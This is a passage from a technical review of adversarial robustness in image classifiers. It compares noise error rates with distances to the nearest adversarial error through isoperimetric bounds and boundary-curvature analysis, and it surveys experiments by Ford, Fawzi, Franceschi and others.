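The claim is weaker as a description of the error set's shape, because a small difference in distance can correspond to a very large difference in probability. On a plot of distances, an image would count as roughly linear whether its nearest error was at half or twice the predicted distance. Suppose that noise causes an error 1% of the time (μ = 0.01) and an attack finds an error at half the predicted distance. Noise would cross a flat boundary there 12% of the time, so the boundary must bend away from the image or the errors must be confined to a limited patch. If the nearest error is instead at twice the predicted distance, only about two noisy copies in a million would cross a flat boundary there, and nearly all the errors that noise produces would need another explanation.

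Only the slope of 2.33 in the plot suggests a half-space, because the points could follow a straight line through the origin even if the boundaries were not flat. Enlarging any error set around the clean image increases σ₁ and the distance by the same factor, so images surrounded by balls of different sizes would also fall on a straight line, though a much steeper one. The published summary does not report how precisely the measured slope matches 2.33.

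Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples can be explained without invoking strange properties of the decision boundary. That seems right for the typical distance on ordinarily trained networks, but the boundaries could still have strange properties, and the indri may be an example.

Gilmer also argues that nobody should be surprised to find a nearest error, because any classifier with errors has one. This is true but much less informative than the experiment, because it would also hold for a network whose nearest errors were 5 away from every image. Adversarial examples were surprising because they are so close to the original images, and only the measured distances are evidence of that.

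### Tests before and since

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar comparison in the opposite direction. They measured distances to the nearest error and predicted how often noise would cause errors. They used three softmax models for handwritten digits. These are linear classifiers, which score each label by a weighted sum of the pixel values and choose the label with the highest score. The three models differed in the strength of the regularisation term used in training.

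For each training image, they moved along the gradient of the loss until the label changed, and recorded the distance. They approximated the distribution of these distances over all images by a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error when its component in that direction exceeds the distance. The difference between this component and the distance is also Gaussian, so the predicted error rate is Φ(−m/√(σ² + s²)), to which they added each model's error rate without noise.

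| Mean distance to nearest error | σ = 0.1, predicted | σ = 0.1, measured | σ = 0.3, predicted | σ = 0.3, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 12.1% | 12.0% | 25.5% | 40.1% |
| 0.47 | 10.2% | 8.2% | 17.0% | 22.4% |
| 1.27 | 11.6% | 9.2% | 12.6% | 11.3% |

Lyu and colleagues describe this as a good fit, and the predictions do rank the models correctly in stronger noise. But these classifiers are linear, so the gaps must come from the method rather than from curved boundaries. The Gaussian approximation allows negative distances, and for the first model it would predict about three percentage points of extra errors even without noise. The near-perfect agreement at σ = 0.1 is therefore partly luck. The calculation also includes only one wrong label per image, while noise at σ = 0.3 can push a digit towards several. To raise the first model's prediction to 40%, we would have to shrink all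 its distances to about 0.4 of their measured values, so a linear model would show a distance ratio of about 2.5. Using μ = 0.01 in the later experiment avoids most of this problem for ten labels.

The same study has an earlier result on training that resembles the later one. Lyu and colleagues trained larger networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which approximates training against the worst small change to an image. The penalty also reduced errors on images with random noise. At σ = 0.3, the error rate fell from 2.42% to 1.29% for one digit network and from 20.17% to 14.36% for another. On CIFAR-10 it fell only from 16.88% to 16.80%.

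However, they drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the arithmetic. They judged worries about adversarial examples somewhat overcautious, because noise too faint to see (σ = 0.01) added at most 0.07 percentage points to the error rates of their softmax models. That judgment holds if nobody is looking for the errors, but an attacker searches for them deliberately instead of relying on random noise.

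Nobody seems to have repeated the clean-image comparison on networks from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence still comes from networks from 2019 or earlier. Recent work on noise mostly addresses other questions. For example, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's mean squared error when its inputs change by a given amount. It treats the network as a black box and does not search for the nearest error.

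Better tools exist for repeating the measurement. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) derives analytical estimates of the probability, 1 − μ, that a single input keeps its label under noise. These estimates would suit this comparison only if, unlike FORM, they do not assume a flat boundary.

For small networks, the distance to the nearest error can be computed exactly, without an attack. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* uses mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, on a digit classifier whose boundary is made of flat pieces. It finds the point in the error set where the Gaussian noise has its highest density, which is the nearest error when the noise is equally strong on every pixel. Comparing this exact distance with an error rate from plain sampling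 would give a distance ratio that a weak attack could not inflate.

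## Measurements from noisy images

An attack can also start from noisy copies of an image instead of the image itself. The shape of the error set then matters less, because for every classifier the median distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error is at most the isoperimetric bound, −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Ford and colleagues measured how close the same five networks come to this bound.

### The experiment and its two plots

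For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and took the median of the 1,000 distances. This takes 200,000 attack steps per image, but the median is stable. With a flat boundary and σ = 0.1, the distances from individual copies have a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the median of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.004. Each point in the plots is a single test image, so a group median cannot hide a mismatch between its two coordinates, as it could in the clean-image plot.

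One plot keeps the noise scale at σ = 0.1 for every image and shows the median distance against the error rate μ. The bound falls as μ rises, from 0.31 at μ = 0.1% to 0.23 at 1%, 0.13 at 10% and zero at 50%. The other plot adjusts the noise scale for each image until μ is 1%, and shows the median distance against that scale, σ₁. The bound is then a straight line with slope 2.33. This plot can also include images that the network almost never mislabels at σ = 0.1.

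In both plots, all five networks were close to the bound, including the two with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had larger distances than the ordinary one, which Ford and colleagues attribute mainly to its lower error rate in noise.

Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021) repeated the measurement with 400 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images in *Heating up decision boundaries*. They used several networks for CIFAR-10, one with the same architecture as in the earlier study, and others for handwritten digits. They divided the median attack distance by the bound and called the result the isoperimetric saturation, which is 1 for a half-space. They estimated μ from 10,000 points spread evenly through a ball of radius σ√n instead of from Gaussian noise. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary cuts off almost the same fraction of either.

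### Above the bound and below it

No training method can raise the true median distance above the bound, because training only determines which inputs belong to the error set, and the theorem holds for every measurable set.

The true distance can be far below the bound. For example, adding parallel sheets of errors, 0.02 apart and a millionth thick, to a flat boundary with μ = 0.01 puts every input within 0.01 of an error. The sheets add only about 0.005 percentage points to μ, so the bound stays at 0.23. Georgiev and colleagues describe a similar case, a dense collection of thin needles, in which the average distance to an error is very small although randomly moving particles seldom hit a needle.

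Even a linear classifier can fall well below the bound if it has many labels, because noise tends to carry a copy towards at least one of the boundaries, which brings the nearest error closer. Suppose that nine wrong labels share the errors equally and that their boundaries are at right angles to one another. With μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the median noisy copy is then 0.16 from the nearest error, a saturation of 0.69. With ImageNet's 999 wrong labels, the same calculation gives 0.46. A network with a saturation of 0.7 may therefore have flat boundaries.

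If the estimate of μ is accurate, a measured median above the bound proves that the attack missed closer errors. Suppose the median distance found by PGD is 0.30 for an image with μ = 0.01 at σ = 0.1. According to the isoperimetric inequality, at least 75% of the noisy copies have an error within 0.30. PGD found an error within that distance for only half of the copies, so it missed one for at least a quarter of them.

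The check works in only one direction. If PGD misses many errors, a point that truly lies at half the bound can appear just under the line, and a reader could not tell from the plot. In the example with thin sheets, an attack that stepped over the sheets would give a saturation near 1, when the true value is below 0.05. The finding that the networks are close to the bound therefore applies only to the errors that PGD can reach. Showing how much lower the true distances are would require an attack that finds closer errors, or an exact search on a small network.

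### Moving along the bound and moving nearer to it

The median distance is the saturation multiplied by the bound, so a training method can increase it in two ways. It can reduce errors on noisy images, which raises the bound and lets the distance rise with it. Or it can rearrange the errors without making them rarer, which brings the distance closer to the existing bound.

An image with μ = 10% at σ = 0.1 has a bound of 0.128, so a median distance of 0.10 gives a saturation of 0.78. If training lowers μ to 1% and the saturation stays the same, the distance rises to 0.18. If μ stays at 10%, rearranging the errors can raise the distance to at most 0.128. Once a network is close to the bound, nearly all further gains in distance must come from making fewer errors in noise.

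This is what Ford and colleagues mean when they write that greater adversarial robustness must bring greater robustness to noise. The claim holds only for noisy copies, and only for increases in distance that exceed the old bound. For an image with μ = 1% and a median distance of 0.18, training could raise the distance to 0.22 without changing the error rate. To raise it to 0.30, training would have to lower μ to about 0.13%.

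Georgiev and colleagues found that noise training and adversarial training both increased the saturation. Both also increased the noise scale at which μ reaches 1%, especially noise training. They cite the 2019 experiment as evidence that defensive training brings boundaries to the bound, but ordinary networks in that experiment were already close to it, so defensive training could add little in this way. The two accounts are compatible, because a network that starts at a saturation of 0.8 can gain at most 25% by moving nearer to the bound, while its gain from moving along the bound has no such limit.

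Part of the increase in saturation could also come from the attack. If defensive training makes the nearest errors harder for PGD to find, the measured distance would increase even if the true distance did not. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) provides some independent support for a real increase, reporting that adversarial training moves the boundary away from images in the dataset and makes it less curved. However, its measurements centre on the dataset's images, so they are only indirect evidence about saturation.

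### What larger distances would require

We can turn the bound around and ask how rare errors must be before a given median distance is possible. The answer is μ ≤ Φ(−d/σ), where d is the median distance. At σ = 0.1 this gives:

| Median distance from noisy copies | Largest possible noise error rate | Equivalent to one error in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.1% | 93 copies |
| 0.5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million copies |
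| 1.0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ copies |

These conditions are necessary but don't guarantee the distance, since every copy can still be close to an error if a few errors are well scattered. They also apply to each image separately, so a network with a poor average error rate in noise may still meet the second condition on its easiest images. Finding out would take millions of noisy copies of each image. Plain sampling couldn't confirm the third condition, though a single error in a million copies would refute it.

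Ford and colleagues plot such curves for several noise scales on ImageNet. To show what the distances mean, they searched at each distance for the image that differs most from the original according to SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity. Even these images showed almost no perceptible change at distances below 5, so a network that matched human vision in this respect would have to withstand changes of that length. At σ = 0.6, a median distance above 5 requires the error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ mentioned earlier (the formula gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷).

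Networks of the time fell far short of this. An ImageNet network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise up to σ = 0.6 mislabelled about 40% of test images in noise of that strength, compared with 27% without noise. More training on noise does not obviously help, because the difficulty is with images the network has not seen. A CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.075 made essentially no errors on noisy copies of its training images but mislabelled 9.6% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.15, the error rates were 0.1% and 22.5%.

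The bound also gives results without any attack. With the CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images have an error rate of at least 10⁻³. For each of these images, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.31 of an error.

### From noisy copies to the clean image

Most people who worry about adversarial examples are concerned with clean images. The theorem does not cover these, because a clean image is very different from a typical sample of its own noise distribution. At σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one noisy copy in 10¹⁶⁰⁰ lies within a distance of 1 from the clean image. Ford and colleagues present the result as being about an alternative notion of robustness, and note that the perturbations on their optimal curves would start from noisy images.

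Whatever the shape of the error region, the clean image's distance to the nearest error is at most its distance to a noisy copy plus that copy's distance to the nearest error. This bound is 5.54 + 0.23, or about 5.8, which is useless when we expect the distance to be 0.23. Less noise would reduce the first term, to 0.55 at σ = 0.01. But if the boundary is flat and 0.23 away, the error rate at that noise level is below 10⁻¹¹⁰, too low for any experiment to measure.

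The two distances can also differ when the boundaries are flat. In the example with nine equally likely wrong labels, the clean image is 0.31 from its nearest error, while its median noisy copy is only 0.16 from its own.

Experimental evidence supports the step. For typical images, both the distance from the clean image and the median distance from its noisy copies were close to 2.33σ₁, and therefore roughly close to each other. The adversarially trained network was an exception, because its clean-image distances tended to lie above the line, which its true median distances from noisy copies cannot exceed. If the attack distances are accurate, this network's clean images are farther from errors than their noisy copies are. This would make sense, because adversarial training removes errors close to the training images but does not directly target errors close to their noisy copies. Noisy copies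 would then give too low an estimate of this network's robustness on clean images.

Comparing the two distances for each image would test the step more directly. The attack would start once from the clean image and then from each of its noisy copies. The ratio of the clean distance to the median noisy distance would measure how unusual the clean image is. This ratio does not require an estimate of μ, though attack errors could still distort it.

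In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) are much more sceptical that noise can reveal anything about clean images. They trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, attacked each image, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack distance. When the radius was five times the attack distance, at least one perturbation changed the label for only 2.6% of the test images on which the attack had succeeded. They conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples, and that training on noise greatly reduces accuracy without making networks much less susceptible to attack.

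A flat boundary would produce the same kind of result, and Sutton and colleagues use one in their simplest proof. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the distance to a flat boundary before 1% of noisy copies cross it, and the radius of their largest ball was only ten times the attack distance. Errors were still surprisingly common in that ball. With a flat boundary at the attack distance, 2,000 perturbations from the ball would produce an error for fewer than one image in 30,000, but they did so for 41% of the susceptible test images. These networks were therefore less robust to noise than a linear classifier with the same attack distances would be. Either the attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest error (a factor of about 1.6 on every image would be enough), or the networks had errors in many more directions than a half-space does.

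The objection still applies to the step itself, which depends on an assumption about the boundary's shape. The conflicting results on training with noise are consistent with this. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attacks on clean images, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement. Both results are compatible with the theorem, because a lower error rate in noise raises the limit for noisy copies but guarantees nothing for the clean image at the centre.

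*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) makes a different complaint, that several earlier theoretical limits on robustness rest on assumptions about the distribution of images that no experiment had justified for real datasets. This objection does not apply to the bound for noisy copies, because the experimenter adds the noise and knows that it is Gaussian. But because the bound depends on this added noise, it does not cover the clean image. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), the test inputs come from an idealised distribution to which the theorem applies, so there is no step from noisy to clean inputs. The difficulty is extending the result to real photographs, for which early experiments suggested a more complicated relationship.

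Ford and colleagues also give a reply that doesn't need the step. They argue that a classifier that mislabels noisy photographs is not secure, however it labels the clean versions. This is a good reason to care about errors on noisy images, but it helps less in finding how far an attacker must alter a clean photograph, because that distance depends on the shape of the boundary between the photograph and its noisy copies.

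## Tests of how flat decision boundaries are

A network can match the linear prediction without being linear. Its scores can vary in complicated ways, provided the decision boundary is nearly flat over the region that noise reaches. On CIFAR-10 at μ = 0.01, noisy copies lie about 24 times as far from the clean image as the nearest error does, so a bend in the boundary too slight to matter near the clean image could matter a great deal at that distance.

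### How much curvature the prediction tolerates

Put the clean image at the origin. Let y measure distance towards the nearest boundary point, which is at y = d, and let x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ measure distance sideways. If the boundary bends gently, its height above each sideways position is

y = d + ½(κ₁x₁² + … + κₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁²).

The κs are the principal curvatures of the boundary. Each has magnitude 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in its principal direction, and is positive if the boundary bends away from the image in that direction.

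Noise produces an error when it carries the image above this surface. Each squared sideways movement averages σ², so on average the surface is σ²T/2 higher than the flat one, where T is the sum of all the principal curvatures. In thousands of dimensions this extra height hardly varies from one noisy copy to the next, so noise meets what is in effect a flat boundary at distance d + σ²T/2. The error rate is then

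μ ≈ Φ(−(d + σ²T/2)/σ),

and the linear prediction, −σΦ⁻¹(μ), comes out as d + σ²T/2 instead of d.

If σ = 0.1, d = 0.233 and n = 3,072, and the boundary curves away from the image in every direction with a radius of 660, as it would if the errors filled a ball, then T is 3,071/660, or 4.65, and the correction is 0.023, which is 10% of d. The error rate is 0.5%, instead of the 1% a flat boundary would give, so the linear prediction is 0.256 and the distance ratio is 0.91. If the boundary curves towards the image by the same amount, the error rate is 1.8%, the prediction is 0.210 and the ratio is 1.11.

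A radius of 660 is more than 2,800 times the distance to the boundary, so the boundary has to be very flat to keep the prediction within 10%. The requirement is stricter for larger images and for more robust networks. With the same σ and d, the boundary for an image of 224 by 224 pixels needs an average radius of about 32,000. For a CIFAR-10 image, the boundary needs an average radius of about 2,600 if it is four times as far away and the noise is four times as strong.

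Only the sum of the curvatures matters, so opposite bends cancel. If the boundary bends away from the image with a radius of 66 in half of the sideways directions and towards it with the same radius in the other half, the prediction changes by well under 1%. With radii of 6.6, it falls by only about 14%. A boundary can therefore be strongly curved in many directions and still match the linear prediction.

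The formula applies only to boundaries that bend gently. For the ball of radius 5.71 around the image, it would give a prediction of 3.0 instead of 0.23.

### Searching in random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues tested flatness without adding noise, by checking whether trained networks follow their square-root law for random subspaces. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error within a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(n/m) times as far away as the nearest error overall, because only about m/n of the squared length of the boundary's unit normal lies in the subspace.

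For linear classifiers with ten labels and m = 250, their theorem implies that the distance in the subspace is between 0.86 and 1.21 times √(n/m)·d, with probability above 95%.

The curvature of a boundary between two labels is defined using the largest ball that touches the boundary at each point and stays on one side of it. Balls are fitted on both sides, and the curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. The square-root law still holds if this curvature is at most a constant times m/(n·d), where the constant depends on m and on how certain the result has to be. The condition is imposed on each pair of labels separately, because the combined boundary has sharp corners where three labels meet, even in a linear classifier. It applies only to labels whose boundaries are fairly close.

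The guarantee is loose. For two labels on CIFAR-10, with m/n = 1/100 and d = 0.233, it applies only if the radius is at least about 280 everywhere. The distance is then between 0.65 and 2.3 times the value for a flat boundary, with 80% probability.

The measurements were much closer to the flat value than that. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images each, with a new random subspace for every image. They searched with a version of DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the boundary of that approximation. They divided each distance in the subspace by √(n/m) times the distance in the full space, so that a flat boundary gives a value near 1.

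| Network | m/n = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 | Flat boundary at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

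The last column is calculated for a single flat boundary, and the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across images. For the digit network, the subspace has only about eight dimensions at m/n = 1/100, so chance alone makes the values vary by about a third. The measured spread almost exactly matches that of a flat boundary. The mean is slightly lower than for one flat boundary, as expected with nine wrong labels, because the search can use whichever wrong label is closest within the subspace.

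The other three networks show small but real departures from flatness. With 1,000 images, the standard error of the CIFAR-10 mean is about 0.006, so chance cannot explain a value of 1.10. The excess means that errors in the subspace are farther away than they would be with a flat boundary, which suggests that the boundary bends away from the image. A search that does worse in small subspaces than in the full space could also produce the excess. Overestimating both distances by the same factor would have no effect, because the factor cancels.

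The distance a test covers matters as much as how well the numbers agree. At m/n = 1/100, the search reaches 10 times the adversarial distance. Noise with a 1% error rate reaches √n/2.33 times the adversarial distance, about as far as a search in five dimensions, whatever the size of the image. For digits this is 12 times the adversarial distance, so the search at m/n = 1/100 covers most of the range, but it is 24 times for CIFAR-10 and 167 times for ImageNet.

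A uniformly curved boundary departs from flatness in proportion to the square of the distance travelled. On the CIFAR-10 network, the excess over the flat value grows from about 1.6% at m/n = 1/16 to about 7% at 1/100, a little more slowly than uniform curvature would predict. If the excess grew in proportion to the range of the noise beyond that point, the linear prediction would be about a third too long and the distance ratio would be about 0.75. On the ImageNet networks, the excess grows from 2% at 1/16 to 4% at 1/100, whereas uniform curvature would predict more than 10%. The test therefore gives no reliable way to extend the ImageNet result from 10 times the adversarial distance to 167 times.

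### Predicting noise from the distance

Franceschi and colleagues used noise itself in their experiments, so their results cover that longer range. Their theory also replaces curvature with a condition that allows the boundary to have corners and wrinkles.

The condition, called local approximate flatness, has two parameters, γ and η. For an image at distance d from the decision boundary, it uses two planes parallel to the plane that touches the boundary at the point nearest the image. One is closer to the image than the touching plane by γd, and the other is farther by γd. The classifier is locally approximately flat at this image if, within a distance η of the image, every point on the near side of the closer plane has the image's label and every point beyond the farther plane has a different label. The boundary can have any shape between the two planes. If γ = 0 and η is unlimited, the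 classifier is linear.

Under this condition, if η is larger than the length of the noise, noise that falls short of the first plane never causes an error and noise that passes the second always does. The error rate is then between those of two flat boundaries at (1 − γ)d and (1 + γ)d, so the linear prediction is within a fraction γ of the true distance. In the CIFAR-10 example, γ = 0.1 requires the boundary to stay inside a slab 0.047 thick out to a distance of nearly 6 on every side. Franceschi and colleagues note that their results still hold if the condition is true only with high probability. Without that allowance, one tiny pocket of errors on the wrong side would violate it.

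Their theorem for Gaussian noise is much less precise than this argument. For a linear classifier with noise of equal strength on every pixel and a 1% error rate, it puts the noise length between 0.33 and 1.10 times √n·d, while the exact value is 0.43 times √n·d. So the evidence that networks' decision boundaries are nearly flat has to come from the experiments.

One group of researchers estimated how much random noise a classifier tolerates from its adversarial distance, using a formula with one adjustable constant. They set the constant to 0.72 on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 1,000 images and an error rate of 1.5%. They then applied the formula to VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images, with noise drawn uniformly from balls of various shapes, and used DeepFool to measure the distance d to the nearest error. They report that the formula predicted the tolerated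 noise accurately for every shape of ball. This is good evidence of flatness, because they didn't refit the constant to the deep network, and at this error rate the noise goes nearly 180 times as far as the adversarial distance. The test can't settle differences of a few per cent, though, because for ordinary round balls the formula gives 0.51√n·d, where n is the number of input dimensions, while the half-space formula gives 0.46√n·d.

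A second experiment tested predictions of how coarsely an image's brightness values can be rounded before VGG-19 changes its label. Rounding moves each pixel by a small, roughly random amount, so it acts much like noise. On 8,000 images, the predicted number of bits needed to keep the label was close to the measured number, and most images kept their label with as few as three bits. But removing one bit doubles the rounding step, so a prediction that is right to the nearest bit could still get the distance wrong by tens of per cent.

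The last experiment added Gaussian noise to only the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet images. For an error rate of 15%, the theory predicted a noise length between half and twice √n·d. Most images were roughly within this range, but those with many white pixels tolerated more noise than predicted. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background and are therefore related to the direction of the boundary, whereas the theory assumed that this direction was random. If so, the prediction could fail even when the boundary is flat, because noise in the background would hardly move the image towards it. The independent noise in Ford and colleagues' experiments avoids this problem.

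### Linearising the network

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* gives two formulas that estimate the noise error rate using few or no noisy copies of the input. Both replace the network with a linear classifier, so using them to compute μ for the distance ratio would be circular, as it is with FORM. But comparing their estimates with those from plain sampling tests how close to linear the network is.

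The first formula, the Taylor estimator, uses the network's scores and gradients at the clean image. For each wrong label, it divides the gap between the correct label's score and the wrong label's score by the length of the gap's gradient, which gives the distance to that label's boundary if the network is linear. The second, the MMSE estimator, does the same after averaging the scores and gradients over a few noisy copies of the image. MMSE stands for minimum mean squared error, because this gives the linear function that best fits the scores over the noise. Both formulas then compute the probability that noise crosses at least one boundary, accounting for the angles between boundaries. In practice, the boundaries were far from perpendicular to one another.

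Averaging a score gap over noise includes the curvature correction. If the gap has a quadratic part, averaging shifts the gap by σ² times the trace of that part, a term that appears in the paper's proof. Dividing this shift by the length of the gradient gives σ²T/2, apart from a contribution from the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The error bounds reflect this correction, since the bound for the Taylor estimator depends on the largest curvature, while the bound for the MMSE estimator depends on the difference between the largest curvature and the average.

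The main test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared each estimator with results from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The MMSE estimator was the most accurate, the Taylor estimator was nearly as accurate, and both were more accurate in weaker noise. For a quadratic boundary, the two estimates differ mainly because of the boundary's average curvature, so their similar accuracy suggests that average curvature had little effect at the noise scales tested.

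The study also trained versions of the network with different penalties on the gradient, which it describes as equivalent to Gaussian data augmentation with an unlimited number of noisy copies. With stronger penalties, the linear estimates stayed accurate up to larger noise scales. The study's explanation is that robust training makes networks closer to linear around each image.

These comparisons are less demanding tests of flatness than they seem, because they use the probability of keeping the label, 1 − μ. In the example with a radius of 660, curvature halves the error rate but changes this probability only from 0.990 to 0.995. When noise is weak or the network is robust, nearly every noisy copy keeps its label, so almost any estimate will be close. Even the network's own confidence in its label, which ignores the noise scale, happened to give good values in weak noise. Comparing −σΦ⁻¹(μ)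 from the two methods would test flatness better. A linear estimate can also fail when the boundary is flat, because the scores may be curved between the image and the boundary.

### Measuring distances and curvature directly

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* examines the directions in which errors are closest. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, the researchers searched for the nearest error, then for the nearest error in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. They also sampled 100 random directions inside the resulting subspaces and searched along each for the boundary. They did this for ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70, each with ordinary and with adversarial training.

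They found 50 such directions for every image. With ordinary training, the nearest error was within a distance of 0.1 for 46 of the 100 images, and the tenth direction led to an error within 0.25 for 89 of the 100. With adversarial training, the nearest error was within 1 for only 60 images, and the tenth direction led to an error within 1 for 19.

A linear classifier with ten labels could not produce this pattern if the search were exact. With one flat boundary, every direction perpendicular to that of the nearest error runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it. With nine wrong labels, the search finds no more errors after nine directions. Real searches are inexact, and limits on pixel values can divert them, but a more general rule still applies. If a linear ten-label classifier has errors at distances L₁, L₂, … in perpendicular directions, and d is the distance to the nearest error,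 the sum of (d/L)² cannot exceed 9. Fifty errors within twice the nearest distance would give at least 12.5. The paper describes the boundary in these subspaces as only marginally farther away than at its closest point, which would put the sum well above 9.

The finding is hard to reconcile with a distance ratio near 1 unless the subspaces are unusual. If the boundary surrounded the image at the same distance in all 50 dimensions, wherever the image moved in the other 3,022, the distance ratio at μ = 0.01 would be about 3.7. Typical ratios for ordinary networks in Ford and colleagues' plot were much lower. So either the boundary surrounds the image less completely than this, or these errors are no longer nearby once the image moves in the other dimensions. Measuring the same networks' errors in noise would help decide between these explanations, but the study did not include this.

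The researchers also measured principal curvatures at boundary points near 50 of the images. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In ordinary networks it tended to bend away on average, and adversarial training made it flatter. The average principal curvature is T/(n − 1), the quantity used in the curvature correction, but the paper plots the values without listing them.

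The direction of the bend agrees with the excess that Fawzi and colleagues found in random subspaces. A boundary that bends away makes the linear prediction too long, so ordinary networks should have distance ratios somewhat below 1, and flattening the boundary should raise them. In the 2019 plot, adversarial training raised distances relative to the linear prediction. But flattening alone cannot raise a network's distances above that prediction, because a single flat boundary matches it exactly.

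Curvature was also much larger in the subspaces built from adversarial directions than in random ones. This probably helps explain why noise and attacks can make the same boundary look so different. Noise spreads a perturbation over all 3,072 dimensions, so the error rate under noise depends mainly on the average over directions, while an attack searches for nearby errors and finds the exceptional directions.

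### What slices can show

Most published evidence for flat boundaries is visual. Fawzi and colleagues said they drew slices because the worst-case curvature in their theorem is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Each slice was a plane containing the nearest error and a random direction, and the boundaries looked almost straight except where two labels' boundaries met. Curvatures estimated from one slice satisfied the theorem's condition even for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions, though Fawzi and colleagues acknowledged that a slice does not measure this worst-case curvature.

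Such a slice is more informative about noise than about the theorem. The boundary's curvature in the slice is a weighted average of all the principal curvatures, and its mean over random slices is T/(n − 1). A few random slices can therefore provide an estimate of the correction σ²T/2, if someone measures the curves rather than judging them by eye. At a radius of curvature of 660, the boundary rises by only 0.023 over a sideways distance of 5.54. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide that shows the whole range of the noise at equal scales, that rise is two pixels. A reader would notice a bend of about 21 pixels, which would double the linear prediction, but would probably miss one that changed the prediction by 10 or 20%. Fawzi and colleagues made bends easier to see by stretching one axis.

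Random slices almost never show the exceptional directions, because a random direction has only a tiny component along any one of them. Ford and colleagues drew their slices through errors that were already known, so those slices overrepresent the exceptional directions.

Measuring the boundary's height in many random directions would be more useful than plotting pictures of it. Starting from the clean image, one would move 5.54 in a random direction perpendicular to the line from the image to its nearest error, then move parallel to that line and record the height h at which the label changes. If each of these parallel lines crosses the boundary only once, the average of Φ(−h/σ) over many random directions is very nearly μ. The heights would show whether an error rate matches the linear prediction because the boundary is flat almost everywhere or because its high and low places happen to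 balance.

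## Exceptions and other model families

Ford and colleagues report that handwritten digits are an exception to the pattern in their photograph experiments. They tested a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained on MNIST, the standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of digits. The attack used in training could change every pixel by up to 0.3. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, this network labelled 78.2% of test images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With pepper noise, which sets random pixels to an extreme value, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network did better only when the pixels were shifted slightly out of place, with 93.2% accuracy compared with 89.5%.

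On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had reduced errors in noise. On MNIST it multiplied them by seven.

### How thresholding separates the two kinds of robustness

Ford and colleagues attribute the exception to thresholding, which other researchers had already noticed in this network. Nearly all pixels in a digit image are close to 0 or 1, so a network can treat pixels below some threshold as fully black and those above it as white. If the threshold is above 0.3, changing a black pixel by up to 0.3 has no effect.

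Gaussian noise has no such limit on how far a pixel can move. At σ = 0.3, about a third of the pixels move by more than 0.3. With a threshold of 0.35, noise would turn a black pixel white 12% of the time, which would be about 95 of the 784 pixels if all flip at the same rate. Thresholding erases the small changes but turns each of these larger ones into a full flip from black to white. The number of flipped pixels grows quickly with the noise, from less than one at σ = 0.1 to about 31 at σ = 0.2.

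A per-pixel limit also allows a different set of changes from a Euclidean limit. Changes of up to 0.3 per pixel fill a box whose corners are 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 from the clean image, as far away as typical noise at σ = 0.3. But the middle of each face is only 0.3 away. A network with no errors in the box could misclassify an image just outside a face, where a single pixel has changed by slightly more than 0.3.

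For a linear classifier, the relation between the per-pixel and Euclidean adversarial distances depends on the weights. Franceschi and colleagues show that the smallest per-pixel change that reaches a flat boundary is |f(x)| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), where f(x) is the classifier's score and the w's are its pixel weights. The Euclidean distance is |f(x)| / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). For a digit image, the Euclidean distance can therefore range from 1 times the per-pixel distance, when only one weight is nonzero, to 28 times, when all weights have equal size. Errors in Gaussian noise depend only on the Euclidean distance, so training could raise a linear classifier's per-pixel distance without changing its accuracy in noise.

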